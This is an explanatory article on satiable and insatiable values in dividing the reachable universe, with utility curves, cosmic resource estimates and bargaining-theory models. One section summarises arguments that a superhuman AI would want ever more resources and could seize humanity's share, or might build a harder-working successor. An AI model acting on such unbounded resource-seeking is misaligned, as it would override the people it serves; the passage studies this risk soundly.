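# Satiable and insatiable values in the division of cosmic resources

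## What satiable and insatiable values are, and what there is to divide

A satiable value is an aim or ideal that a bounded amount of resources can fulfil completely or almost completely, such as the aim that every person on Earth live long and in comfort. An insatiable value can always be fulfilled further with more resources. One example is the aim of creating as many happy lives as possible, wherever there is matter to support them. On one crowded planet the two are hard to tell apart, because people who hold either kind have far fewer resources than they would need. The difference would become clear if a civilisation from Earth ever settled other stars and galaxies, and people, states or other agents with different aims had to divide the resources they found.

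Some argue that this division would be lopsided. Holders of satiable values would have little reason to bargain hard, take risks or race for distant stars once they can expect to meet their needs, while holders of insatiable values would always have a reason. Most of the reachable universe would then end up serving insatiable values, whatever their merits and however few people held them at the start. A person who needs only one galaxy loses nothing when somebody else takes the other billions, provided that person can get the one galaxy and keep it. Even then, it remains an open question whether the division would be fair.

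### The curves

Simple functions make the difference exact. Let y stand for the share of all resources that a value controls, from 0 to 1, and u for how well the value does with that share, where 1 is the best it could do with everything. Let s be the satiation point, the share beyond which a satiable value gains nothing. Then:

- hard satiation: u = min(y/s, 1)
- gradual satiation: u = 1 − e^(−y/s)
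- linear: u = y

A linear value is an insatiable value for which twice the resources are twice as good.

If s is 1%, a graph of value against share shows hard satiation as a steep straight line that reaches its maximum at a share of 1% and is flat after that. Gradual satiation starts with the same slope but begins to level off immediately. It reaches 63% of its maximum at a share of 1% and more than 99% at a share of 5%, so here s measures how fast the value approaches its maximum rather than marking a strict cut-off. The linear value is a straight diagonal line from zero to the maximum at a share of 100%. The table adds a square-root curve for comparison.

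| Share of resources (y) | Hard satiation, s = 1% | Gradual satiation, s = 1% | Square root of y | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 39% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 99.3% | 22% | 5% |
| 50% | 100% | almost 100% | 71% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | almost 100% | 100% | 100% |

Economists say a good has diminishing marginal utility when each extra unit adds less than the one before. Gradual satiation is an extreme case of this. The first percentage point of the universe adds 63 points to u, the second adds 23, and the tenth adds less than a hundredth of a point.

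Diminishing returns alone do not make a value satiable, though. The square root of y has diminishing returns, since the first percentage point is worth far more than the last. Yet a holder with this curve who already had half of everything would still gain 29 points from the other half. The curve also has no ceiling in absolute terms, because quadrupling the resources always doubles the good they do. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how narrow a target the best possible futures are, separates bounded views from views that are "sublinear" but unbounded. The square root is unbounded, so it counts as insatiable.

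### Why the same curve describes risk

The curves also determine how much risk a value's holder will accept, because decision theorists use gambles to measure worth. Forethought counts one future as more than twice as good as another exactly when a 50–50 gamble between the better future and near-term extinction is preferable to a guarantee of the other. Any set of preferences yields a numerical scale of this kind if it ranks every pair of prospects and meets a few other consistency conditions set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Some moral views don't meet these conditions, for instance because they treat certain outcomes as incomparable, and so they have no curve. Where a curve does exist, a bend in it is equivalent to a dislike of risk, so a holder who claims to value galaxies linearly but turns down fair bets on them does not have a linear value in this sense.

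Suppose someone can choose between a guaranteed 1% of the universe and a one-in-ten chance of all of it, with nothing otherwise. Under the linear value, the gamble is worth 0.10 and the guarantee 0.01, so its holder gambles. Under hard satiation at 1%, the guarantee is worth 1 and the gamble 0.10. Under gradual satiation, the guarantee is worth 0.63 and the gamble 0.10, so the holder of either satiable value takes the guarantee. Under the square root value, the two options are worth the same.

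Holders of satiable values are cautious mainly around the satiation point, s, where their attitudes to a double-or-nothing gamble differ most from those of holders of linear values. Under hard satiation, the curve is a straight line until it reaches s. A holder who needs 1% of the universe and has only 0.2% is therefore indifferent between keeping it and taking a one-in-five chance of the full 1%, just as a holder of a linear value would be. A holder who needs 1% and has 10% can lose nine tenths of it and be no worse off.

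People seem to get diminishing value from additional resources, at least in their private affairs. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper on how to govern a world with machines far more capable than humans, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume that most actors have fairly rapidly diminishing utility in wealth and are therefore averse to risking it. They say the same of power, since most people would rather have certain control over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of control over ten lives. This is plausible for what people ordinarily want, but it doesn't settle what the same people would want on behalf of a moral ideal.

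### What satiable does not mean

Satiable values can require vast resources, though the word "satiable" may wrongly suggest modesty. A plan for a monument that takes up 40% of all reachable galaxies is satiable, with s = 0.4, and its holder has as much reason as any maximiser to want the 39th per cent.

Whether a value is selfish also doesn't determine whether it is satiable. An altruist who wants to end poverty on Earth has a satiable aim, while an egoist who wants as many years and as many copies of himself as matter allows has an insatiable one. Bostrom and colleagues list ethical ideals, aesthetic projects and expressions of compassion among the things a very rich civilisation could realise with a minute fraction of its resources. Insatiable values need not be expansionist in the usual sense, since someone who holds them may want to build nothing. Forethought mentions environmentalist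 views on which most of the accessible cosmos should remain a nature preserve for ever. Such a view is insatiable if every further untouched star counts as a gain.

Someone with a satiable value can care about the distant future as much as anyone else. They may want a single galaxy to flourish until its last stars go out, trillions of years from now, and care about the last century as much as the first. Their value is satiable because a bounded amount of resources can satisfy it, whether or not it discounts later times.

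The terms are older than the question of how to divide cosmic resources. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called a principle satiable if people can meet it completely, and insatiable if they can always satisfy it to a higher degree. Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, reports that Raz thought the principle of making people happy was satiable and the principle of maximising pleasure was insatiable. Raz also thought that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics were both satiable and "diminishing". Edward doubts that Raz can consistently hold this, because in later work Raz imagined a lifeguard with three people drowning on one side and two on the other, and said there is reason to save all five even though nobody could. If there can be reason to do the impossible, Edward argues, then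 some foundational principles may be insatiable.

The objection is weaker against a definition in terms of resources. The lifeguard's task has an end, and a second lifeguard would complete it. A value can be satiable and still go unmet because its holder has too few resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors applied the idea to the division of future wealth in a paper whose first version dates from 2016. They argue that it would be desirable for some "resource-satiable values" to get the small fraction of resources that satisfies them. These are values that have a little support, face no direct opposition, and conflict with stronger values only over resources.

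### How much there is

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. On the standard picture of the universe, it is finite because the expansion of space is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years, with the expansion factored out, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within the limit, less than 5% of those astronomers can observe now, and that they contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

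Bostrom and colleagues give a smaller figure of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, citing Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). Much of the gap comes from the assumed travel speed. Ord's total is an upper bound for travel at the speed of light, while Armstrong and Sandberg modelled self-copying probes launched at 50%, 80% and 99% of it. A LessWrong summary of their paper, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in six hours*, gives 116 million, 762 million and 4.13 billion reachable galaxies at those speeds. The rest of the gap must come from the assumed number of stars in an average galaxy. An older estimate in *A Map of the Universe*, that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, is near the bottom of Ord's range.

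The endowment shrinks quickly as ships get slower. By Ord's rule, the reachable volume is proportional to the cube of the ships' top speed, so ships limited to 10% of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter reachable at light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates fall by a factor of about 36 when the speed drops from 99% to 50% of light speed, whereas Ord's rule would give a factor of about 8. They assume that each probe is propelled only at launch and slows as space expands, while Ord assumes that ships maintain their speed.

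How much of the matter anyone could use is far less certain. Ord notes that 98% of it is dark matter or very thin gas between galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. The limit on how many galaxies are reachable depends on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the acceleration, continuing to behave roughly as it seems to now. If the acceleration stopped, there would be no such limit, and "a share of everything" would no longer have a clear meaning.

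These uncertainties matter little for the question of shares. One galaxy in 20 billion is 0.000000005% of the endowment. The Milky Way is brighter than the average galaxy, so its share is larger when measured by starlight, at about a billionth on Ord's figures for the power output of the Milky Way and of the whole affectable universe. If the fastest possible probes start at half the speed of light, one galaxy is one part in 116 million. On each estimate, a value that a single galaxy satisfies has a satiation point at least a million times lower than the 1% in the worked example, or 200 million of the 20 billion galaxies. A compromise that reserves the Milky Way for such values would therefore take almost nothing from a linear value.

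A galaxy can also support more computation if its holder waits, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that one galaxy computing 500 billion years from now might do at least as much as a billion galaxies that had to finish and send back their results within about 150 billion years, before expansion cut them off. He treats this as an upper bound on the gain from waiting, since hardware may not work in such cold. Waiting multiplies a galaxy's value to any holder who can do it, so it does not change anyone's share, but it makes it easier to believe that one galaxy could be enough.

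### Share and satisfaction

How well a value does in a division of the endowment can be measured by its share or its satisfaction. Its share is the fraction of resources it controls. Its satisfaction, u in the table above, is how much it achieves as a fraction of what it would achieve with all the resources.

Suppose that a value with hard satiation at 1% of the universe and a linear value each start with half of the universe. The satiable value is 100% satisfied and the linear value 50%. If all but 1% of the universe then goes to the linear value, the satiable value loses 98% of its holdings but remains fully satisfied, while the linear value's satisfaction rises to 99%. Transferring a further 0.9% of the universe barely changes the shares and raises the linear value's satisfaction by less than one point, but it cuts the satiable value's satisfaction from 100% to 10%.

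For a satiable value, therefore, almost all the differences that matter are between shares so small that a table would round them to zero. Bostrom and colleagues similarly observe that it might hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gives 0.1%, 1% or 10% of its income in foreign aid, so long as it gives something. They call a guarantee of that small floor "epsilon-magnanimity", and calculate that a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size could pay every person $40,000 a year out of 5% of output.

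Satisfaction is also an incomplete measure. It compares each value only with that value's own maximum, so the fact that one person's value is 100% satisfied and another's is 50% satisfied is not evidence that the first person is better off or that the second has less to complain about. For someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible, the missing 50% means ten billion galaxies without them.

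## Conceptual arguments on whether any value stays satiable

The flat stretch of the satiable curve is so far an assumption. Several writers doubt that any real agent's curve has one. If they are right, no agent would be content with a galaxy for long. Their arguments vary considerably in strength.

### One insatiable want among many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the simplest reason for doubt in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They have AI in mind, but the argument applies to any agent with several wants:

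1. An agent with complicated preferences cares about many different things.
2. At least one of those things can always go a little better with more resources.
3. A sum of satiable preferences and one insatiable preference is insatiable.
4. So the agent always prefers to have more resources.

The desire for oxygen is strong but satiable. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but almost nobody keeps stockpiling oxygen canisters. A person who wants only so much oxygen might still go on improving the world for as long as it was cheap and easy. Someone with both preferences is insatiable overall.

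The third premise is true, as a small change to the hard satiation curve shows. Let ε be the weight of an extra, linear want:

u = min(y/s, 1) + εy

The maximum is now 1 + ε. With s = 1% and ε = 0.01, the first 1% of the universe brings u to 1.0001 out of a possible 1.01. The holder then has 99% of the value they could ever achieve, but would still take the rest of the universe if they could have it without giving anything up. They fit both definitions, because they are insatiable in always wanting more and nearly satiable in having little left to gain. (Gradual satiation also fits both, since its curve never becomes perfectly flat.) This holder would trade a guaranteed 1% of the universe for a gamble on all of it only if the chance of winning were better than 99%, whereas the holder of a purely linear value would take any chance above 1%.

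That reply is good as long as ε is small, but ε measures the worth of the entire endowment, so even a very faint interest in each galaxy can make it large. If someone cares about one more galaxy a millionth as much as about all their satiable wants together, their ε over 20 billion galaxies is 20,000. They would swap the guaranteed 1% for any chance above 1.005% of getting the whole. To keep ε below 0.01, they would have to care about each galaxy less than one two-trillionth as much as about their satiable wants.

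Small stakes also don't protect anyone whose resources can be taken freely. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people like them and hardly anyone wishes them harm. Other people want land and wood, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up the land they already have. If nothing stands in the way, a desire for more with a weight ε of only one in a billion is enough to motivate taking others' resources. But an equally weak desire to leave others alone would be enough to prevent it, because one planet adds so little to the satisfaction of a linear desire. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity, but they doubt it would have any reason to give up even that.

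They also regard the sum argument as a simplification. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page on the site, says the underlying reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than "push a little, then stop, and build nothing that pushes harder". *Can we just make it lazy?* adds that a lazy agent might find it easiest to build a hard-working one. These are predictions about what AI training would produce, and they concern effort more than wants. How much someone likes work doesn't determine how much they want, and a person who hates work can still want the whole universe. But a similar problem arises for satiable values. A holder whose curve is flat beyond s has no reason to go further but also no reason to stop there, so it would be indifferent if the easiest plan overshot by a billion galaxies.

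### Doubt and defence

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that only wants a particular car to be red. It can never be completely certain that the car is red, so it could always use more energy to check. Nor can it be certain that the car will stay red, so it could always build more defences against anyone who might repaint it, including aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. If more resources always add a little certainty or safety, even an agent with this one small aim has a use for every star.

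The value of further checking depends on how fast the remaining doubt shrinks. If each galaxy devoted to checking halves the chance of error, thirty galaxies bring it below one in a billion, and the other 20 billion galaxies together can lower it by less than one in a billion. This is the gradual satiation curve again. Even if the chance of error falls much more slowly, to 1/(1 + r) after r galaxies, 999 galaxies, a twenty-millionth of the endowment, reduce it to one in a thousand. More resources don't reduce some doubts at all, such as a person's doubt about whether the car ought to have been red.

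Defence is a harder case because how much is enough depends on the attacker's strength. Suppose a holder needs only one planet, a hostile rival controls everything else, and the holder's chance of keeping the planet equals its share of their combined strength. A holder with a share y of all resources then keeps the planet with probability y/(y + (1 − y)) = y, so the value it places on resources is exactly linear, even though it needs only one planet. But this result assumes that a unit of resources counts equally in attack and defence. If each unit counts a thousand times as much in defence, a holder with 1% of the universe keeps the planet with a probability of 91%. Against aliens from outside, a satiable holder could also rely on neighbours with linear values, who would have to guard the same frontier for their own sake.

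So the certainty argument gives a reason to want more resources, but getting them would make almost no difference. The protection argument could matter a great deal, but only if resources are hard to defend.

### Bounds set over the whole universe

Some people reject linear values because of the gambles that these seem to favour. In an example from Forethought, a linear value ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed utopia of a hundred billion happy people in and around the solar system. Putting an upper bound on value avoids this. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who wrote *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that the most natural kind of bound makes no practical difference:

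1. As good things accumulate, the value of the whole universe rises ever more slowly towards a limit.
2. The universe is far larger than the part humanity can affect, and very probably contains a vast number of other civilisations.
3. Humanity can therefore move the universe only a tiny distance along the curve.
4. A tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.
5. So the value is almost linear in the resources that humanity can control.

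For example, suppose the value of the universe is w/(w + K), where w is the total good it contains and K is the amount of good at which value reaches half its upper limit. Let K be 1% of the good humanity could create with the whole cosmic endowment. If the universe is otherwise empty, using the first 1% of the endowment brings 50.5% of the gain available from using all of it. Now suppose the value function is the same, but other civilisations contain a million times more good than humanity could ever create. The first 1% of the endowment then brings almost exactly 1% of the available gain, and the first half brings 50.00003%.

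The fourth step assumes that humanity's stretch of the curve is nearly straight. This requires the stretch to be short compared with the distance over which the slope changes, and a big universe doesn't guarantee that. Take gradual satiation, with value equal to 1 − e^(−w/K). If the amount of good elsewhere is B, every difference humanity can make shrinks by the same factor, e^(−B/K), so the curve keeps its shape over humanity's stretch. If K is 1% of humanity's resources, the first 1% still brings 63% of the available gain, though the entire gain is now tiny. Under hard satiation, someone who wants at least N happy beings to exist somewhere has a linear value until the universe contains N of them, and places no value on any more. The argument therefore works for bounds that the universe approaches slowly, or that lie far beyond anything humanity could add, and fails for some others.

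Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average wellbeing of everyone in them, becomes nearly linear in the number of people humanity adds if a much larger population exists elsewhere. Suppose that Z beings live elsewhere at an average wellbeing of c, and humanity adds n beings at an average of w. The overall average changes by n(w − c)/(Z + n). When Z is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − c)/Z, so doubling the number of people added roughly doubles the change, which is an improvement only if w is above c. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove similar results for a wide range of views that don't simply add up the value of each life, and credit Carl Shulman with an informal version from 2014. They are confident that the population humanity can't affect is orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population.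 They call it plausible that it is also much larger than the number of people who could ever live within humanity's reach, which would have to be true for the average view to be close to linear over all the resources humanity could use.

A value can avoid the argument if its bound applies to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. But MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the Forethought essays, notes that such views violate stochastic dominance: they can favour one gamble over another even when the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total goodness, and a better chance of reaching some. This is awkward for a theory of the good, but less of a worry for ordinary attachments. Someone who wants the people of Earth to live long and in comfort isn't judging the universe as a whole, so the existence of distant aliens doesn't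 make their preferences closer to linear. The argument is therefore a much bigger problem for impartial moral ideals than for love of a particular place or people.

Suffering creates a further problem for a bound on the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more natural method is to total goods and bads separately, apply a bound to each total, and then add the two results. Suppose that one star system of happy people gets halfway to the upper bound, that bads count as heavily as goods, and that civilisation fills all 10^22 reachable star systems. If one part in 10^22 is bad, that is a whole star system of suffering, which makes the future less than half as good as it could have been. If the remaining distance to each bound halves with every further star system, ten bad ones out of 10^22 destroy 99.9% of the value. MacAskill compares one part in 10^22 to a world with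 $400 trillion of wealth spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent on bad things, though the correct figure is about four millionths of a cent, which is still tiny.

Someone with this view can get all the good they need from a few stars, but cares intensely about what happens around all the others. They may not need to own those other stars, since a reliable promise that nobody will use them to cause suffering would work just as well. Their desire for resources is therefore satiable, but they demand a great deal of other people's conduct, a demand that has no limit if the harm from suffering is unbounded.

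The alternative is to subtract bads from goods first and then apply the bound. This is satiable and tolerant of flaws, but it leads to what Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by many more galaxies of happiness, would be no better than extinction. On this view, adding one happy planetary system would make it a mostly great future. This is hard to believe, as they say. Raising the bound so that one system matters less doesn't fix either method, because a value with a high enough bound is close to linear.

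Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) describes another kind of bound. MacAskill, who developed the idea with Christian Tarsney, suggests that near-duplicates of a good life add less and less value, with their total approaching a limit, while new kinds of good life keep adding value. He says a world's value depends on its total welfare and on how widely that welfare is spread across different types of life. Such a value is satiable if there are few enough types that a thousand galaxies could hold plenty of each, but if there are more types than stars, someone who holds it would always have a use for another galaxy.

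### Rank

No amount of production can satisfy certain human wants for everyone. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs from relative needs. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, and Keynes thought these might be met within a century. Relative needs are needs to feel superior to others, and he wrote that these may be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they". Economists now use the term "positional goods" for things whose worth lies in outranking others, such as first place in a contest. According to Schwitzgebel's *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) treats positional goods as an exception even in a world where technology can supply almost anything instantly. Funk, in *Economic Possibilities for the Grandchildren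 of John Maynard Keynes*, builds a growth model on Keynes's distinction, with relative needs as the main source of insatiability, and finds that insatiable needs typically lead to the "wrong kind" of growth.

If rivals can always raise the standard, no fixed amount of resources is enough, but it doesn't follow that status seekers need more stars. Suppose two people care only about owning a unique title, and one has ten galaxies and the other nine. At auction, the richer bidder wins and pays about nine galaxies. If both were a thousand times richer, the same person would win and pay about nine thousand. The extra stars would raise the price without changing who wins. The contest wouldn't use up the stars either, because the payment would go to the seller, who may spend it on something else.

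A desire for status may not stay satiable when rank depends on holding or using resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of wanting more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic rival has. The satiation point is then one more than the rival has, and both sides keep raising it. They could save about 90% of the resources by agreeing to build a tenth as many each, since the ranking would be the same. But if the rival has a linear value and takes billions of galaxies for other reasons, the status seeker must either match that or find another contest. People often find another contest, as when a chess champion has status without owning more land than a king.

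### What wealth and reflection do to wants

Even someone who now cares mostly about satiable things may devote almost all their resources to something else if they become rich enough. Suppose a person values c stars' worth of private comforts at 1 − e^(−c), and values each star devoted to some linear aim at one millionth. The marginal value of comfort is e^(−c) per star, which falls to one millionth when c is about 14. A person with ten stars would therefore devote them all to comfort, while a person with a hundred billion would devote about 14 to comfort and the rest to the linear aim. Keynes described a version of this in 1930, when he wrote that it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself.

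Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, if people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to whichever wants diminish most slowly, but they don't accept the common optimistic view that these wants will be altruistic. An egoist's wish for more years of life, more copies of himself or more shrines in his honour need not diminish at all. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* mentions people who might collect galaxies like stamps. As evidence, Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return yields $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. It rightly calls this weak evidence. Much of the other 94% presumably stays invested, so we can't tell from the figure what its owners ultimately want. Surveys of people's wants are more direct evidence.

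Reflection might also enlarge people's aims. Yudkowsky and Soares describe asking people who say they have no vast ambitions whether they might consider wiping out malaria if a friendly genie granted their wishes and listed every side effect. The example shows that modest people can want large things when effort is no obstacle, but not that they want unlimited things, because ending malaria is a satiable aim that needs less than one planet's resources.

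Moral uncertainty is a better reason to think that reflection leads to insatiable wants. If someone gives some credence to a linear view and some to a satiable one, and averages the two, the sum argument applies again. With equal credence and both views scaled from 0 to 1, a share equal to a satiation point of 1% brings only 50.5% of the maximum. This result depends heavily on the choice of scale, though. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to fixing every view's best feasible future at 1, because the linear view would then lose weight whenever astronomers found the reachable universe to be larger. In the 1920s astronomers found it to be over a billion times larger, and anyone who scaled the views this way would have cut the linear view's weight in everyday choices to less than a billionth of what it had been. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible put more at stake for unbounded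 views. A footnote in *Better Futures* gives an opposing argument, that before knowing what the world is like, holders of an unbounded view would want most of their influence in worlds where far more value is possible, and would accept very little in this one.

Insatiable values can also drift towards satiability. Keynes expected that once accumulating wealth no longer mattered socially, people would come to see the love of money as a sickness. Linear values favour wild gambles, which might persuade some people who hold them to accept a bound on value. MacAskill observes that a classical utilitarian might decide that the best use of resources is to look for ways to create infinite value, or to trade acausally, which means cooperating with civilisations too distant to contact by predicting what they would do in return. In either case, the best prospects would be pursued first, so returns would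 diminish and a seemingly linear value could become almost satiable in practice. Under some ways of comparing infinities, however, the value would be linear again.

Reflection is therefore not guaranteed to make people's values either more or less satiable. Forethought doubts that most people would follow the results of reflection, since they might find their idealised selves alien. Wealth more reliably makes people's values less satiable, but only if they already have some want, however weak, that diminishes slowly as it is met. Anyone who foresees such a change in themselves has a reason to care whether they strike a bargain before or after it.

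### Which values are satiable

| Kind of value | Satiable? | Scale | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort and long life for the people of Earth | Yes | A planet or a solar system | People don't want endless copies or endless extra years |
| A fixed project, such as one flourishing galaxy | Yes | The size of the project, plus checks and defences | Defence is much cheaper than attack |
| Satiable wants plus a faint linear want | In stakes, though not in appetite | The scale of the satiable wants | The linear want is small even when added up over all galaxies |
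| As many happy lives as possible | No | None | Its holder doesn't turn to aims with diminishing returns, such as acausal trade |
| Impartial good, bounded over the whole universe | Usually not in practice | Far beyond the cosmic endowment | Much good exists elsewhere, and the universe approaches the bound slowly |
| Average wellbeing | Not in practice | Far beyond the cosmic endowment | The population elsewhere dwarfs humanity's entire future |
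| Good that humanity adds, bounded, with bads subtracted first | Yes | About one star system, if the bound is low | Scale tipping is acceptable |
| Good that humanity adds, bounded, with bads counted separately | Yes for goods; prevention of bads may extend to every star | A few star systems for goods | Others can credibly promise not to cause suffering |
| Variety of good lives | Unknown | However much room all the types need | The number of worthwhile types is limited |
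| Rank won by skill or by owning unique things | No amount satisfies everyone, but more stars don't help | Set by rivals' wealth | Rank doesn't depend on using up resources |
| Rank won by holding the most | Only for whoever is ahead | Just above the rival's holdings | Rivals don't agree to a limit |
| Copies, years of bliss or galaxies for oneself | No | None | Each further one is worth as much as the last |

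## Bargaining models with one stock of resources

A satiable party's share depends on whom it bargains with and on what happens if they cannot agree. Bargaining theory gives exact answers for simple cases. In the simplest, a satiable party and a linear party divide one uniform stock, such as many identical galaxies, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The satiable party receives a share y and the linear party the remaining 1 − y.

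The satiable party nearly always ends up with the smaller share, but if it needs very little, it loses almost no satisfaction as a result. Parties whose values level off slowly, or only in part, lose the most.

### The Nash solution

*On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter 2002) explains four conditions that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for a bargaining outcome. No other deal may be better for both parties. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway must not change the outcome. Changing the units in which either party's utility is measured must not change it either. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximise the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. When disagreement is worth zero to both, that product is u(y) × (1 − y).

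Under hard satiation, u is y/s until the party reaches its satiation point s, so the product is y(1 − y)/s, which rises until y is one half. Beyond s, the satiable party gains nothing more, so the product is 1 − y, which falls as y grows. The maximum is therefore at y = s whenever s is at most one half. A party that needs 1% of the universe gets 1%, and the linear party gets the other 99%. A party that wants to build a monument taking up 40% of all galaxies gets the whole 40%.

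A principle from the economist Frederik Zeuthen helps explain why the linear party, which always wants more, doesn't push the other below 1%. The principle leads to the Nash solution in Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). Each side compares what it would gain if the other gave way with what it would lose if talks collapsed, and the side with less to gain relative to its possible loss concedes. Suppose the satiable party demands 1% and the linear party offers 0.5%. The satiable party stands to gain 50 points of satisfaction by holding out and to lose 50 if talks fail. The linear party stands to gain half a point and to lose 99, so it concedes. If the satiable party then demanded 2%, it would have nothing to gain by holding out and all 100 points to lose, so it would have to back down.

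*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's condition about removing unchosen deals with the condition that a party must not end up worse off when the range of possible deals shifts in its favour. The resulting solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Under hard satiation this means y/s = 1 − y, so y = s/(1 + s). If s is 1%, the satiable party gets 0.99% of the stock, and both parties are 99% satisfied.

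The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is harder on a satiable party with large needs. The monument builder gets only 29% of all galaxies and reaches 71% satisfaction, although an equal split would have given it more than it needs. This happens because the rule requires both parties to be equally satisfied, and the linear party cannot be fully satisfied while the other has any galaxies.

### Slow satiation costs more than early satiation

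Under gradual satiation, the party still gains a little from resources beyond s, so the Nash solution gives it more than s when s is small. The product (1 − e^(−y/s)) × (1 − y) is largest where

s(e^(y/s) − 1) = 1 − y.

When s is 1%, the Nash solution gives the satiable party about 4.6% of the stock, which brings it 99% satisfaction. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 3.4% and leaves both parties about 97% satisfied. When s is 30%, the Nash solution gives the satiable party about 35% of the stock and a utility u of 0.69, whereas an equal split would give it 0.81. The whole stock would give it only 0.96, so its satisfaction is 71% under the Nash solution and 84% under an equal split.

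| Satiation point s, gradual satiation | Share under Nash | Satisfaction under Nash | Satisfaction from an equal split | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 4.6% | 99.0% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 21.8% | 88.7% | 99.3% | 11 |
| 20% | 30.1% | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14 |
| 30% | 34.7% | 71.1% | 84.1% | 13 |
| 100% | 44.3% | 56.6% | 62.2% | 6 |

Compared with an equal split, the party with the smallest needs gives up the most resources but loses the least satisfaction. The loss of satisfaction is greatest when s is about 20%, because the curve then bends enough to weaken the party's bargaining position but not enough to make the missing resources worthless to it.

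Insatiable values with diminishing returns show the same pattern. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024) note in *Bargaining via Weber's law* that if two parties value their shares at y^p and (1 − y)^q, the Nash solution gives the first party p/(p + q) of the stock. A party with value y^a therefore gets a/(1 + a) when bargaining against a linear party. If a is 0.5, it gets a third of the stock and 58% satisfaction, compared with 71% from an equal split. If a is 0.25, it gets a fifth, and its satisfaction is 17 percentage points lower than under an equal split. If a is 0.01, it gets 1%, but its satisfaction is only 4 points lower.

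The holder of the square root value is insatiable but gets less than the monument builder, who is satiable and gets 40%. Being insatiable is therefore not an advantage in itself.

A party with a strong satiable want and a moderately strong linear one does worst. In the mixed value u = min(y/s, 1) + εy, the two wants have equal weight when ε is 1. If s is again 1%, the Nash product beyond that point is (1 + y)(1 − y), which falls as y rises. The party therefore gets 1% of the universe and 50.5% of its maximum satisfaction, although an equal split would give it 75%. It has so much to lose if talks fail that it cannot hold out for more. Its share rises above 1% only when ε exceeds about 1.02, and reaches 25% at ε = 2 and 45% at ε = 10. People who divide their moral confidence equally between a satiable and a linear view, and scale both from 0 to 1, are in this position.

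Other rules can favour the party with diminishing returns. *Gains from trade*, a LessWrong post, proposes a bargaining solution that rescales the parties' utilities, and a comment on the post applies it to two people who start with one unit of resources each. Alice values resources linearly. Bob values resources beyond his first unit at a ninth of the rate, and resources beyond 1.9 units not at all. Because Bob could gain so little, the rescaling multiplies his utility by ten, and he ends up with 1.9 of the two units. Alice gets only 0.1 units but could keep one by walking away, so it is hard to see why she would accept this rule. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, raises a similar objection to compromises that add up normalised utilities. He studies civilisations that cannot communicate but might still cooperate, and suggests that they could converge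 on the Nash solution because it is the only one that meets certain plausible conditions.

### When risk aversion weakens a bargainer

In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result behind these figures. If one bargainer is more averse to every risk than another, any opponent does better against the more risk-averse one, under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions (restated in Rausser and Simon 2016, *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*).

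For the Nash solution, the reason is short. At the agreed division, one more unit of resources must bring both parties the same proportional gain, so

u′(y)/u(y) = 1/(1 − y)

when the opponent is linear. A more risk-averse party has utility φ(u), where φ is increasing and bends downwards, with φ(0) = 0. Bending the curve this way lowers the proportional gain on the left at every division, because φ′(u) × u is less than φ(u). The two sides can be equal again only at a smaller y.

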